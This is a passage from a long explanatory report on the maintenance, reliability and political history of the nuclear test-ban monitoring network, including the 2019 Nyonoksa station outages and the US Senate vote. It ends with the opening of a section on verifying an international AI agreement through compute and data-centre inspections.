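Work on a station can continue during conflict. Niger has faced years of insurgent attacks, and its army seized power in 2023, but the commission was renovating the country's primary seismic station in 2025. In Libya and the Central African Republic, by contrast, construction had not begun by 2019. It may be easier to keep a station running during a conflict than to start one, because operators and officials already have something to maintain.

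### Nyonoksa: five stations in ten days

On 8 August 2019, an explosion on a platform in the White Sea, near the village of Nyonoksa in northern Russia, killed at least five nuclear engineers. Russian officials said it had happened during a rocket test involving "isotope power sources". Outside experts suspected a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

| Date in August 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | The explosion takes place |
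| 10 | CTBTO says four of its stations detected an event at the time of the explosion; the radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stop sending data |
| 13 | The stations at Bilibino and Zalesovo stop |
| 18 | Lassina Zerbo, then head of CTBTO, makes the outages at Dubna and Kirov public |
| 20 | Zerbo says that Bilibino and a fifth station, Peleduy, are working again |

Dubna and Kirov were the two Russian stations nearest to the explosion. Zerbo also published a simulation in which the plume reached them on 10 and 11 August, just as they stopped sending data. Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues", according to a Reuters report in The Fiji Times.

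The Russian explanation is possible. Russia's defence ministry ran all the affected stations, and they might have shared equipment or communications links, so one fault could have affected several of them. But that fault would have had to begin at the two nearest stations as the plume was due to arrive, then reach others three days later. Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who worked closely with the CTBTO, called the pattern "fairly suspicious" in DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, because the affected stations were the ones that air from the area would reach.

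Meduza pointed out in *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) that the defence ministry had also conducted the failed test. It asked what Russia could gain by switching off the stations after its officials had admitted both the explosion and the release of radioactivity. One plausible answer is that the filters could have revealed what exploded. A simple isotope power source produces heat from the decay of one radioactive material, while a reactor splits atoms and leaves a characteristic mixture of products. According to an online log at the University of Vienna (2019), fission isotopes pointed to a reactor accident by 26 August, so if Russia was trying to hide this, it had failed in less than three weeks.

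Three seismic stations and one infrasound station recorded the explosion, so the missing data did not conceal the event itself. Norway's radiation authority also found traces of radioactive iodine near the Russian border but could not link them to the accident. The outage mainly affected the evidence that other stations were least able to replace.

When Peleduy and Bilibino came back online, they began sending their stored readings, and Zerbo praised Russia's "excellent cooperation", according to RFE/RL. This is some evidence against a deliberate cover-up, or at least a lasting one. However, CTBTO did not comment that day on the two other stations it had earlier reported had stopped transmitting. All the stations eventually resumed, but the cause of the outages remains unproven.

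### Is silence evidence?

Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) raised the question of how likely the Russian outages were to happen by chance. The probability can be roughly estimated. Russia had seven radionuclide stations working at the time. If each was out of service 5 per cent of the time, the most the requirements allow, and failed independently of the others, at least four would be out together on about one day in 5,200, or one day in 14 years. The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this estimate, because a shared network fault would make simultaneous outages far less surprising.

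An outage is also stronger evidence of a secret test when the station is normally reliable. Suppose a government would certainly switch off a station on the day of a secret test. If the station is normally down on 5 per cent of days, an outage that day is 20 times as likely with a secret test as without one. If the station is normally down half the time, an outage is only twice as likely. Noble gas systems delivered 87.3 per cent of their expected data in 2024, according to CTBTO, which would give a ratio of about eight.

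A short, well-timed outage at a reliable station attracts attention. But when a station has sent no data for years, as in Iran, the lack of data on a particular day is almost no evidence that the state is hiding something. A state with something to hide therefore has a reason to keep its stations unreliable all the time. The best protection is to keep every station's normal availability high, so that unusual outages stand out.

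Even when stations stop sending data at a suspicious time, analysts can tell little from that about what happened. Nyonoksa was an accident, not a nuclear test, and a government may cut off data to protect a military secret unrelated to the treaty. Analysts would still need seismic signals, satellite images or radioactive traces from elsewhere.

### What anyone can do about it

While the network operates provisionally, no one can force a state to send data. Zerbo told EARTH Magazine that the CTBTO was running the network "as if we were into force", but the magazine noted that nobody can legally impose the treaty's penalties until it takes effect.

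Facility agreements make ordinary faults easier to fix, but 39 per cent of all facilities belong to hosts that have not signed one, according to CTBTO's *Facility Agreements*. An agreement also doesn't guarantee data, because CTBTO's staff can do little if the operator doesn't want a station to transmit. Russia's agreement had been in force since 27 December 2006, according to CTBTO's *Russian Federation's support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and it covered all five stations that went silent in 2019.

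That leaves questions, technical help and publicity. Zerbo used all three in 2019, and two stations were back within two days of his public statement. The timing suggests publicity may have helped, although the operators might have been about to fix the fault anyway. Publicity seems to have had less effect on Iran in 2007. A signatory that withholds its data keeps its access to everyone else's, so it loses little except goodwill.

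Entry into force would add some pressure. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO, parties could demand an explanation, suspend the rights of a state that failed to correct a problem, or take the matter to the United Nations, but the host state would still own the station and control its power supply.

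## What does it take to keep the network running for decades?

Stations also stop sending data because their equipment wears out. The underwater part of a hydrophone station had to last at least 20 years without maintenance (Haralabus, Stanley and colleagues, *Re-establishment of the IMS Hydroacoustic Station HA04, Crozet Islands, France*, 2017). In 2026, the six hydrophone stations had a median age of 20 years, and the oldest was 26 (CTBTO, *Hydroacoustic Supplier Event 2026*).

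Much of the network is ageing at the same time. More than half of the planned facilities were already in place by October 2006, when North Korea held its first nuclear test. When a station changes an important part, the CTBTO has to revalidate it, which means checking again that it meets the specifications. Xyoli Pérez Campos, who directs the CTBTO's monitoring division, uses revalidations as a rough measure of how much equipment has been renewed. In *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System* (2025), she counts 60 revalidated stations against 273 certified ones. She calls the backlog "technical debt", meaning replacement work that the CTBTO has put off and still has to pay for.

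### How much data arrives

The table gives CTBTO's figures for certified stations in 2024. The last column converts them into days without data for an average station.

| Network | Share of expected data delivered | Days lost per station |
|---|---|---|
| Infrasound | 97.54 per cent | 9 |
| Radionuclide (particles) | 95.53 per cent | 16 |
| Primary seismic | 87.82 per cent | 45 |
| Radionuclide (noble gases) | 87.32 per cent | 46 |
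| Hydroacoustic | 84.52 per cent | 57 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 84.14 per cent | 58 |

The particle stations only just met their requirement to deliver 95 per cent of their data. Primary seismic stations must deliver 98 per cent, which allows them to lose about seven days of data a year, but they lost more than six times that.

A low average can be mostly due to a few stations that are down for months, because of a fault or because the host has cut them off. If one of the 45 certified primary stations sent nothing all year and the other 44 worked perfectly, the average would be 97.8 per cent, which is below the requirement.

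Half of the station at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean sent no data throughout 2024, which lowered the hydroacoustic figure. But even if the CTBTO counted the whole station as down, that would explain only 9 of the 15 missing percentage points, so other stations must have had outages too.

### What to replace and what to run longer

The secretariat can't afford to replace everything on schedule, so it ranks the work by risk. Doury, Ketata and Kramer, in *Modelling IMS seismic and infrasound networks sustainment needs*, describe a method that divides each station into subsystems, such as sensors and computers:

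1. Staff estimate how likely a part is to fail from its age as a share of its expected life.
2. They estimate how much a failure would matter. For an infrasound sensor, this depends on whether anyone still makes or supports the model and on how many sensor sites the station has.
3. They combine the scores for the whole station and take its data availability into account.
4. They assign the upgrade to a two-year period within a 20-year timeline, which also allows for parts that need replacing several times.

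For example, an 18-year-old sensor with an expected life of 20 years has used 90 per cent of that life. Replacing it is more urgent if the manufacturer no longer supports it or if the station has four sensors rather than eight.

The model produces a recommendation, and managers still decide. It doesn't yet include remoteness, harsh conditions or supply problems, although the authors want to add them. These omissions are serious because all three factors affect how long a station stays down after a failure.

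Estimates of how long equipment will last come from manufacturers, station operators and about 20 years of breakdown records. The CTBTO prioritizes parts that fail often or would cause long outages, and keeps robust parts in use beyond their planned life. This has saved money so far, but spare parts for old equipment are running low.

In 2025 the secretariat helped maintain or repair more than 130 stations, some of them remotely. It also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working properly or were about to. Sixty-two recapitalization projects, which replace or renovate a station or its major components, were under way or finished that year.

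Only 13 of the 62 were finished, however. The network has 319 certified systems, made up of 293 stations and 26 noble gas systems. At 13 a year, renewing them all once would take about 25 years. Renewing them every 20 years would require 16 a year. One year is a small sample and the projects vary greatly in size, but that pace would not reduce the backlog.

### Letting undersea cables run until they break

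The hydrophone stations are the most expensive to build and the hardest to maintain. Zampolli, Çorakçı and Metz, in *Lifecycle of IMS hydroacoustic hydrophone stations, and technical approach to their sustainment*, set out a different policy for each part:

| Part | Expected life | Main dangers | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics on shore | About 5 years | Ageing, power surges | Replace before failure |
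| Cable near the shore | Well over 40 years | Anchors, fishing, surf, corrosion of its protection | Inspect every one to five years, repair after failure |
| Cable in deep water | Well over 40 years | Fishing, landslides, currents | Repair after failure |
| Group of three hydrophones | More than 25 to 30 years | As for the deep cable, plus constant strain from currents | Replace after failure |

Perez Campos and Grobbelaar (2025), in *The development of a long term strategy*, advise against running equipment until it fails, because a failed station may send no data for a long time. Running a deep-sea cable until it fails still makes sense, because an anchor or a landslide can cut a new cable as easily as an old one. Replacing a working cable early would cost a lot and barely reduce the risk.

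Inspections can prevent some failures near the shore. *The sustainment of the IMS Hydrophone Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT* (Haralabus, Stanley and Zampolli) reports that divers at Cape Leeuwin in Australia found the cable's cast-iron casing failing in 2018 and 2019. At Juan Fernández, off Chile, a buoy with a flashing light warns ships not to anchor on the cable.

But if the commission waits for a cable to break, it needs to be able to repair the cable quickly, and three stations have been out of service for years.

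Engineers first installed the Crozet hydroacoustic station, in the southern Indian Ocean, in early 2000, according to *installation of new stations in the hydroacoustic monitoring network*. It was damaged during a repair and then in several anchoring incidents, as *Installing a Hydroacoustic Station at the Crozet Islands* (2012) recounts. The commission had to replace the cables, hydrophones and shore equipment. Only ships can reach the islands, the nearest port is nearly 3,000 kilometres away, and the weather permits work at sea only during a short southern summer, according to *Installation of IMS Hydroacoustic Station HA04 Crozet* (2017). The new station was in place on 29 December 2016, and CTBTO (2017) announced its certification the following June.

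A tsunami destroyed the Juan Fernández station in 2010. Rebuilding it took four years and cost over $20 million, according to CTBTO's *Welcome back HA03*. That is more than the commission's Capital Investment Fund receives in an average year for the whole network. Data from the rebuilt station reached Vienna on 2 March 2014.

That same month, a cable broke 189 kilometres from Diego Garcia, more than 1.5 kilometres below the surface. The hydrophones south of the island kept working, but the northern group sent no data for 12 years. The U.S. Navy surveyed the seabed to help decide whether to repair or replace the cable.

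A cable ship finally made the repair in 2026. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* describes how the ship lowered a grapnel, a kind of anchor that cuts a cable and holds on to one end. The crew first raised the end that led to the hydrophones, connected it to test equipment on board, and found that the hydrophones still worked. They then recovered the other end, closer to shore, and spliced in a new section with better armour. On 17 June 2026, data from the northern group reached Vienna again. All 11 hydroacoustic stations are now fully operational. CTBTO says none of the network's other three monitoring technologies has reached this point.

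The United States and Britain supported the repair, with help from Denmark, Finland, Israel and Slovakia. CTBTO did not give a price in its announcement, but said the repair avoided the cost of a full rebuild and supports the case for repairing old stations instead of replacing them. That case holds for this station, though the crew was also lucky. They grappled the cable on the first try both times, which CTBTO says is unusual, and nobody could be sure beforehand that the hydrophones had survived. Any assessment of the saving should also account for 12 years of poorer coverage in the northern and western Indian Ocean.

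### Auxiliary stations that depend on gifts

Auxiliary seismic stations delivered the smallest share of their data in 2024. Their hosts must pay to run and repair them, and the worst problems are in developing countries where the station doesn't belong to a larger seismic network with its own maintenance programme. *International collaboration for sustaining CTBTO International Monitoring System auxiliary seismic stations* (Sundod, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) also mentions old equipment, harsh conditions and changing technical requirements.

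The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help pay for some of these stations. In 2025, two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operations. The secretariat also worked to stabilise stations in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka, and bought equipment for Bangladesh, Djibouti, Morocco, Peru and the Philippines.

A host country might want a working station for its own purposes. Italy and the EU funded the Indonesian repairs. CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025) says that Indonesian institutions also receive the data and use them to strengthen the country's tsunami warnings. That gives Indonesia a reason to maintain the stations, but not necessarily the money to do so.

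Gifts work well for a single repair but are a poor way to pay for routine maintenance. A donor can choose which countries to help and can stop when its budget is tight, but a station needs new computers every few years. Although auxiliary stations matter less than primary ones for detecting an event, they help locate it precisely.

### The twenty-year plan

In 2023 the secretariat proposed a two-stage plan for the ageing network. The first stage covered the most urgent work in 2024 and 2025. For the second, staff estimated what the network would need over the 20 years from 2026. *Building the International Monitoring System Sustainment Strategy* (Perez Campos, Grobbelaar and Rocco) describes the papers issued to member states. The first, in February 2023, set out the two-stage approach. Later papers covered the technical method (February 2024), long-term requirements (August 2024) and financial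 scenarios (September 2024 to January 2025). A committee of outside experts advised on the methods. By August 2025 the secretariat had issued seven papers, and it expects to update the strategy every six years.

The cost estimates depend heavily on how long each part lasts. A $300,000 part adds $30,000 a year if it lasts ten years, but only $25,000 if it lasts twelve. The secretariat therefore also calculated how the totals change under different assumptions.

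Perez Campos and Grobbelaar conclude that there is a "critical funding gap" but don't give its size. As a rough comparison, the commission's Capital Investment Fund received about $558 million from 1997 to 2025. If renewing the network once over 20 years cost the same amount, it would take about $28 million a year, nearly 50% more than the fund's past average. Inflation would raise the cost, but the true figure could be lower because some of the past money already paid for upgrades and many sites won't need new buildings or roads.

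Perez Campos and Grobbelaar put about 36 per cent of stations at the recapitalization stage of their life cycle and 51 per cent in ordinary operation and maintenance. They list 15 risks, most of which delay would make worse:

- Stations of similar age could fail at the same time.
- Specialised suppliers could disappear, and old equipment could become more expensive to maintain.
- The network could miss important events, or locate fewer of them to within the 1,000 square kilometres allowed for an inspection.
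- Advances such as quantum computing could undermine the security of the data.

Secretariat staff wrote the slides, and they did not state how likely each risk is. The secretariat would receive the extra money. The availability figures give their case some support, especially for primary seismic stations. But infrasound stations are old too, and they delivered over 97 per cent of their data, so age need not lead to long outages if someone maintains the stations.

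In 2025 the secretariat gave member states detailed options and costs for the next stage, including what to do about auxiliary stations. Members could pay more, accept having more stations out of service, or rely more on help from outside the regular budget. They could also change who pays for auxiliary stations, although the treaty makes the hosts responsible for those stations' running costs. So far they have frozen the budget for 2026 and 2027.

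Perez Campos and Grobbelaar expect the secretariat to respond to a shortage by relying more on voluntary help and on states' own monitoring. That could preserve much of the ability to detect explosions, since many national seismometers are very good. But a state can choose whether to share its data, so signatories without good instruments would lose some of the equal access to data the common network gives them.

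### Replacing old equipment with something better

New equipment can also make the network more sensitive. A new generation of noble gas systems can detect smaller amounts of xenon and should break down less often. One type is already in certified operation at Rio de Janeiro, Takasaki, Spitsbergen and Stockholm. Engineers installed five new-generation systems in 2025. France has lent the commission another type, the SPALAX-NG, which staff and station operators use for training in Vienna.

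Better sensitivity could help in cases like North Korea's test of January 2016, when Takasaki detected only one form of radioactive xenon and analysts could not date the gas. A more sensitive system would have a better chance of measuring a second form, though it still couldn't detect gas that never left the ground.

Progress under water has been slower. The hydrophones in each group are linked, so a failed component can mean replacing the whole group. Engineers have designed connectors that a remotely operated vehicle could unplug and reconnect on the seabed, and so replace only the failed part. *Next steps in the development of a Modular Design Hydrophone Mooring Prototype* (Zampolli, Haralabus and colleagues, 2018) describes early work on a prototype. By 2025 a first connecting unit had passed a test, but the full system needed more testing. The commission may introduce part of the design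 the next time underwater equipment fails. It also invited suppliers to meet in Vienna in September 2026 to discuss repairs and a prototype for the next generation of stations.

### Keeping the expertise

The Group of Scientific Experts first met fifty years ago, so no one can rely on the network's designers to maintain it. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar list the loss of engineering knowledge as one of 15 risks.

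Much of the remedy is routine. The secretariat's staff train local operators whenever they visit a station, and they are building a library of documents for each station. They are also reducing the number of software versions used on the stations' computers, so an engineer who knows one station can more easily work on another.

The data centre has a similar problem with its older software. Sandia National Laboratories described a system with duplicated code and outdated technology that was increasingly hard to maintain. The replacement now under development is meant to last more than 20 years and be easier for new programmers to change.

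Other programmes bring new people into the field. EU and Italian funding brings national experts to Vienna to work with the commission's technology. In 2025, Australia, France, South Korea and Russia had experts or junior staff there to supplement the regular workforce, and a mentoring programme for women early in their scientific careers had a record 40 participants. This participation shows interest in the work, but not whether the commission will have enough people with rarer skills, such as seismic array design or deep-sea cable repair.

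Cable repair is especially hard to learn on the job because the commission does it so rarely. Nearly a decade passed between the installation at Crozet and the repair at Diego Garcia. Before that repair, the teams on the ship, on the island and in Vienna rehearsed the critical steps several times, and the shore team used artificial data to practise for when the hydrophones came back online.

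## Did building the network early help the treaty?

Since 1997 the signatories have budgeted more than $3.1 billion for the network, and its treaty is still not in force. People make three claims about what the early building did for the treaty:

- It makes ratification more likely, because governments can see that the monitoring works.
- It discourages testing even without ratification, because a state that tests in secret expects to be caught.
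- It gives states much of what the treaty offers, so they have less reason to ratify.

All three could be true, for different states. The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. The Senate voted on the treaty in 1999, when the network barely existed, and American scientists reviewed the technical questions again after engineers had built most of it.

### The Senate vote of 1999

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings until Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements, on missile defence and climate change. In late September 1999 the Republican leaders suddenly offered a quick vote, and the Democrats accepted their terms on 1 October. Twelve days later the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed, according to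 USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). Only four Republicans voted in favour.

Doubts about verification were prominent in the debate. Shortly before the vote, the CIA had concluded that it could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance, according to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group. Richard Lugar, a Republican senator who had supported several earlier arms control treaties, also opposed this one. Lugar (1999), in *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT*, gave reasons that better monitoring could only partly have answered:

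| Lugar's objection | What could have answered it |
|---|---|
| The United States could not detect explosions below a few kilotonnes | More and better stations |
| A state could muffle a test in a cave or a mine | Better stations, but only in part |
| Governments disagreed about which very small experiments counted as tests | An agreed definition |
| An inspection needed 30 of 51 votes, and a state could close off 50 square kilometres | Different treaty rules |
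| Sanctions would not deter a determined state, and a permanent member of the Security Council could veto them | Governments that were more willing to punish violators |
| American weapons might deteriorate without tests | Proof that laboratories could maintain them by other means |

Lugar did not expect the verification system to be good enough "even if it is ever fully deployed", so finishing the network sooner would probably not have won his vote.

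NTI considers the last objection in the table perhaps the most serious raised in 1999. The treaty would ban every nuclear explosion, however small, indefinitely, while the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which uses computer simulations and laboratory experiments to check American weapons, was still new.

Supporters and opponents also disagreed about how good the monitoring had to be. Paul Robinson, who directed Sandia National Laboratories, told senators that tests below one kilotonne could be useful for some weapon designs and that monitoring would probably never identify them reliably. Daryl Kimball, who campaigned for the treaty, replied in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that monitoring only has to catch tests that matter militarily. He argued that designers learn too little about a modern two-stage thermonuclear weapon from a test below a few hundred tonnes.

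Kimball also claimed that all the available systems together could monitor explosions of one tonne or less. Lugar's figure for the United States, a few kilotonnes, was more than a thousand times higher. Many senators knew little about the treaty, as Lugar complained, and they had less than two weeks to decide whom to believe.

Many senators had already decided how to vote. According to the Arms Control Association, Jon Kyl, the Republican who organised the opposition, had 34 senators committed against the treaty by 14 September. That was enough to block it, more than two weeks before the parties agreed to hold a vote. By the end of the month he had 42. The hearings ended on 7 October, so the expert testimony could have changed very few votes.

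Senators could have formed their doubts about verification before the hearings, so these early commitments don't show that the doubts were insincere. Kyl (1999), in *The Real Story*, denied that hidden political motives explained the result and wrote that the Senate had rejected a bad treaty. But 62 senators asked to postpone the vote, and a small group of opponents refused. One of these opponents argued openly that a delay would let the White House claim victory. Joseph Biden, who supported the treaty, said before the roll call that the vote was about "ending the regime of arms control" (Congressional Record, *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote*, 1999). A few more seismic stations would not have changed the mind of a senator who distrusted arms control in general.

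### Better evidence, but no second vote

In 2002 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the technical questions as they had stood at the time of the vote. The stewardship programme was then in its early stages, and the network had almost no working radionuclide stations. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) updated that review and found large improvements:

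- The network's seismic stations could detect explosions well below one kilotonne anywhere in the world, provided that nobody had muffled them.
- The radionuclide network was nearly complete and had surpassed most expectations.
- Better monitoring had made it harder to disguise a test as a mining blast.
- The United States could keep its weapons safe and reliable without tests if it paid for the necessary work. Its ability to do so was better than the 2002 committee had expected.

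With these findings, the committee answered much of what Lugar had written about detection and the American stockpile, but not his objections to the inspection rules, the missing definition or weak enforcement. The committee also found that America's own monitoring, much of it classified, was better than the international network. A senator who trusted American intelligence therefore had little reason to care how complete the network was.

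Supporters expected the new evidence to help the treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) argued that technical progress should address the concerns behind many of the "no" votes, and predicted that the Senate would take up the treaty again in 2010. Neither President Obama nor any president since has brought it to a vote, so nobody knows how many senators the evidence would have persuaded.

There are signs that the treaty would have had too few supporters in the Senate. In 2007 Kyl and 36 other Republican senators supported a letter objecting to a colleague's call for ratification. That made 37 likely opponents, three more than needed to block the treaty. By 2011 Kyl opposed the treaty even more firmly than in 1999, according to BASIC's *Senator Kyl and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* records that eleven days after the 2012 review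 appeared, a conservative research institute in Washington hosted three experts who disputed that the review had settled the matter.

Opponents could also repeat arguments that the network did not affect. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* pointed out that the text was identical to the one the Senate had rejected and still did not define a nuclear test. Bailey's *The CTBT Remains Fatally Flawed* (2016) focused on weak enforcement and on very small explosions, which the network cannot always resolve. Lugar had raised the same points in 1999, so opponents were not simply retreating to new objections.

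The American record therefore gives little support to the claim that better monitoring leads to ratification. Better monitoring removed one reason for voting against the treaty, but opponents had several others, and a two-thirds majority needs many votes from both parties. No one can tell whether a finished network would have changed the result in 1999.

### Tsunamis, Fukushima and new members

The timing of other countries' ratifications also fits the claim poorly. By the Arms Control Association's count, 28 of the 44 required countries had ratified by early 2000. The first stations were only then being certified, so those governments had ratified on the basis of a planned network. Eight more ratified as the network grew to over 300 facilities, and one of those, Russia, later withdrew its ratification. But the most willing governments probably ratified first, so ratifications would have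 slowed with or without a network.

Outside the group of 44, the network may have helped the treaty more, largely because its data have other uses. Those uses were controversial at first, and Randy Bell, who directed the data centre in Vienna, told EARTH Magazine that some had wanted to restrict the data to monitoring nuclear tests.

In December 2004, an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed more than 200,000 people around the Indian Ocean. The network recorded the earthquake, but the commission had no arrangement for passing its data to tsunami warning centres. The data could help these centres because they have to estimate quickly where an earthquake happened and how strong it was, and many of the network's stations already transmitted continuously. In 2005 the commission's members agreed by consensus to provide the data on a trial basis. Those members included China, Egypt,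 Iran, Israel and the United States, none of which had ratified the treaty.

The earthquake off Japan in March 2011 showed how much the system could record. Seismic and hydroacoustic stations detected the earthquake and the tsunami, infrasound stations picked up an explosion at the Fukushima nuclear power plant, and radionuclide stations tracked the radioactive material it released. The station at Takasaki, about 200 kilometres from the plant, detected the material first. Within two weeks the material had reached stations in eastern Russia, on the American west coast and in Europe. In all, 35 stations detected it.

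The accident also tested the calculations that analysts use to trace xenon, because this time they knew where the material came from and could forecast its path. The particles reached the stations within hours of the predicted times.

Scientists have found many smaller uses. Infrasound stations can detect volcanic eruptions thousands of kilometres away, which could help warn aircraft about ash. When a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013, stations in Alaska recorded the sound three times as it travelled round the Earth. Radionuclide stations have detected caesium from the Chernobyl accident when forest fires burned trees that had absorbed it. Bell argued that this research also helps the monitoring. A signal that interests a biologist or a meteorologist may be noise to someone looking for nuclear tests, and a better method of finding it can also be used to remove it.

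Some governments have linked these benefits to their membership. Thailand ratified in 2018 and agreed the same year to receive tsunami data. Cuba's science minister mentioned earthquake warnings before her country signed and ratified in February 2021. These examples don't prove that either country ratified because of the data, and neither is among the 44 countries that must ratify before the treaty can take effect. The data are also a better reason to sign than to ratify, since countries get access once they sign.

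### Testing stopped before the network existed

Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty and have carried out fewer than a dozen since, according to AP. North Korea conducted six of the later tests. India and Pakistan conducted the others in May 1998, before any of the network's stations had been certified.

The five recognised nuclear powers stopped even earlier. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996, a few months before the signing. The network cannot have caused these decisions, although the prospect of a treaty may have influenced the later ones. At most, the network has helped keep testing from resuming.

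Governments also had their own reasons to stop testing. The National Research Council found that the nuclear powers had kept their weapons programmes going without tests. They could probably also modify their weapons without testing, as long as they stayed close to designs they had already tested. This limit favours countries that have tested a lot, above all the United States, which carried out more than half of the 2,000 tests (Kimball, *The CTBT at 30*, Arms Control Association speech, October 2026). If everyone resumed testing, China would probably learn more than the United States.

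An American politician could therefore support a halt to nuclear testing without supporting the treaty. During the 2000 election campaign, a spokesman for George W. Bush said Bush backed the moratorium on testing but not the treaty. Bush kept both positions as president.

The network might still deter a secret test by making detection more likely. Suppose a government would gain 1 unit from a test and lose 3 if caught. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss is 0.6, so the test looks worthwhile. Raising the chance to 90 per cent raises the expected loss to 2.7, which outweighs the gain. But if the government would lose only 0.5 by getting caught, it would test even if detection were certain. This is why Lugar worried about enforcement as well as detection, and why the network did nothing to stop North Korea, which announced its tests.

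The network's effect is also hard to separate from that of national monitoring. A government planning a secret test already had to consider American satellites and sensors. Terry Wallace, a seismologist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told EARTH Magazine that the United States and other developed countries would always look first to their own capabilities. He thought the international network mattered more to the many signatories that lacked them, because it assured them that someone was watching everywhere. The network also lets governments discuss the same evidence when the United States does not want to reveal its own.

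This reassurance could make testing less likely, since a government that believes its rivals are not testing has less reason to test. But governments rarely announce the tests they decide against, so the available evidence cannot show how many tests, if any, the network has prevented.

### Accusations of secret tests

The restraint came under pressure in late 2025, when President Trump accused Russia and China of testing and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, repeated that Russia would test only if the United States did so first.

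In an earlier speech with the same title, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball said that by September 2026 the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive tests. He believed that the White House was still exploring its options. He expected strong opposition from Congress and the public if Trump tried to go ahead, and warned that other countries would then test too. Better monitoring would not prevent an American test that Trump announced in advance.

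The network matters more when one government accuses another of testing in secret. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency accused Russia of very small tests on Novaya Zemlya, and the CTBTO answered that its stations had detected nothing unusual. American officials also say that tremors near Lop Nor in 2020 were a Chinese test. According to the Arms Control Association, the data from the CTBTO's network and other civilian networks were inconclusive.

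The data could not settle the question in either case. Other governments could check the American statements against the data, which gave them a reason not to accept those statements on trust. But the data could not clear Russia or China either, because an explosion can be too small for the stations to detect or identify.

An inspection might have helped. The National Research Council judged that inspectors would probably find evidence of an explosion larger than about 100 tonnes if they knew where to look and nobody obstructed them. It also found that agreements to make test sites more transparent could ease concerns about explosions of up to about a tonne.

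The Arms Control Association and other groups proposed such transparency in 2005, when they asked the nuclear powers to adopt confidence-building measures at their test sites. Some states dismissed the idea as premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who headed the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, suggested that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments. These experiments use nuclear material but are not supposed to start a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the visitors could check that none occurred. The three governments have built or hosted dozens of monitoring stations under the treaty, but they have no working arrangement of this kind for the explosions they now argue about.

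### Does free access to the data weaken the case for ratifying?

As the Japan Institute of International Affairs warned, governments may lose interest in the treaty if the network runs for too long without it.

The American debate gives this worry some support. In early 2000 Kimball wrote that the Senate's vote had denied the United States the benefits of the treaty's monitoring and inspections. The United States still has no right to inspections, but it has had the monitoring data ever since, so supporters can no longer present the data as a new benefit of ratification.

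Soon after the vote, Ralph Alewine, who then ran the Pentagon's nuclear treaty programme, described the network as a bargain for the United States, which was "buying into a big system at 25 cents on the dollar". In 2012 the National Research Council recommended that the United States help complete and maintain the network "whether or not the CTBT enters into force". This was sensible advice for monitoring, but it also meant that the United States could get what the committee wanted from the network without ratifying the treaty.

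However, some opponents of the treaty in Congress tried to remove the network's funding in 1998 and again in late 1999. They failed, and supporters of the treaty expected Helms to try again. If opponents had believed that getting the data without ratifying would keep the United States out of the treaty, they would have had a reason to protect the funding. The Bush administration came closer to treating the network as a substitute for the treaty when it opposed ratification but paid for the monitoring stations.

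None of the opponents' arguments described above relies on free access to the data. India, Pakistan and North Korea have no right to the data, and they have not ratified the treaty either. Lack of access has not been enough to bring them in, though withholding data might still work with other states, because these three had other reasons to stay out.

Nobody has tried cutting off data to signatories that refuse to ratify, and doing so would be risky. The United States and China together are due to host 51 of the 337 facilities, and the United States is asked to pay more than a fifth of the budget. If they responded by withdrawing their stations and money, the remaining members would have a much weaker network.

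When Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, it kept its access to the data and its seat in the commission, which shows how little a state loses by withdrawing ratification. Having little to lose made the decision easier for Russia, but there is no evidence that it led to the decision.

According to AP, Floyd said in April 2026 that China, Russia and the United States needed a way to ratify together. That would solve the problem of each government waiting for the others. The network can help them check one another after they ratify, but it cannot make any of them ratify first.

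## What would have to be built to verify an AI agreement?

The test-ban network can detect an explosion from a distance because the explosion shakes the ground in other countries. Computers that train an AI model give off no such signal. Satellites may reveal a large building and its power lines, but other states can't reliably find out what the computers inside are calculating. Most of the equipment for verifying an AI agreement would therefore have to be installed inside the inspected state's data centres, with its consent.

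Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. They do this on AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. A data centre holds thousands of these chips, with the power, cooling and fast cables they need. The total amount of calculation is called compute. Anyone can copy data or software, but chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so most verification proposals start with them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) also describes compute as one of the most promising routes to verification.

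### What an agreement could limit

The simplest rule would cap the number of operations used to train a model. Another could restrict how models are used, for example by forbidding companies to release a powerful model until it passes certain safety tests. States could also control the pace of development by halting work on a model while its risks looked unmanageable.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that much of the verification is the same for all these rules. Inspectors would need to confirm four things:

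- The operator really did the work it declared.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
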